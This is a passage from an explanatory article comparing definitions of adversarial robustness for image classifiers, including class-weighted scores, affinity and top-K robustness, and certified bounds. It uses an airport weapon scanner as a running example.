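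This makes the test less demanding for similar classes, but an image still counts as a failure if an allowed change switches its label from "foxhound" to "wolfhound". The weight also depends on where the pixels move, and an adversarial change can produce the label "wolfhound" without making the picture look more like a wolfhound.

In tests on six ImageNet classifiers, the weighting changed no score by more than a percentage point. The best classifier had a robust accuracy of 32% without it and 31% with it. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that the classifiers can't tell distant classes apart under attack.

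The same logic that links untargeted and targeted robustness casts doubt on that explanation. The weighted version allows only a subset of the changes that the unweighted one allows, so true robust accuracy can't be lower with the weights. Yet three of the six classifiers scored a point lower with them. The researchers made ordinary AutoAttack images and then shrunk the changes to fit each set of allowed changes, which evidently missed some errors. A search designed for each set might find a larger difference or no difference.

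### Which definition suits the scanner?

The airport scanner's first label has to stay within the category of weapons. Affinity robustness comes closest to requiring this, if one approved group contains all the weapon classes and nothing else. Relaxed top-K robustness would accept a certified set of "shotgun" and "umbrella", and the scanner might then let the gun through. Projected Displacement would count a swap between two shotgun labels as a failure, even with the weights. A dog breeder needs the exact class, so the right standard is ordinary untargeted robustness rather than any of the looser definitions.

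Affinity robustness is stricter than the scanner requires. Suppose the clean ranking is shotgun, rifle, umbrella, revolver, and the worst an attacker can do is move the revolver to the top. The label is always a weapon, but the image gets no certificate because the top class changes, the top two change, and any longer list includes the umbrella. A simpler test is to attack the scanner directly and count any label outside the weapon category as an error, as Dong and colleagues did when they aimed AutoAttack at broad classes. This test can reveal failures but, like any attack, can't prove that the scanner is safe.

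Certificates can prove that no attack within a given budget will change a classifier's prediction, but so far only for some images. Leino and Fredrikson estimate how fast the logits can change by multiplying a limit for each layer. This is quick but may greatly overestimate the change, so their networks may reject images even when no attack could change the prediction. On CIFAR-100, the affinity version rejected 59.9% of images with a small budget.
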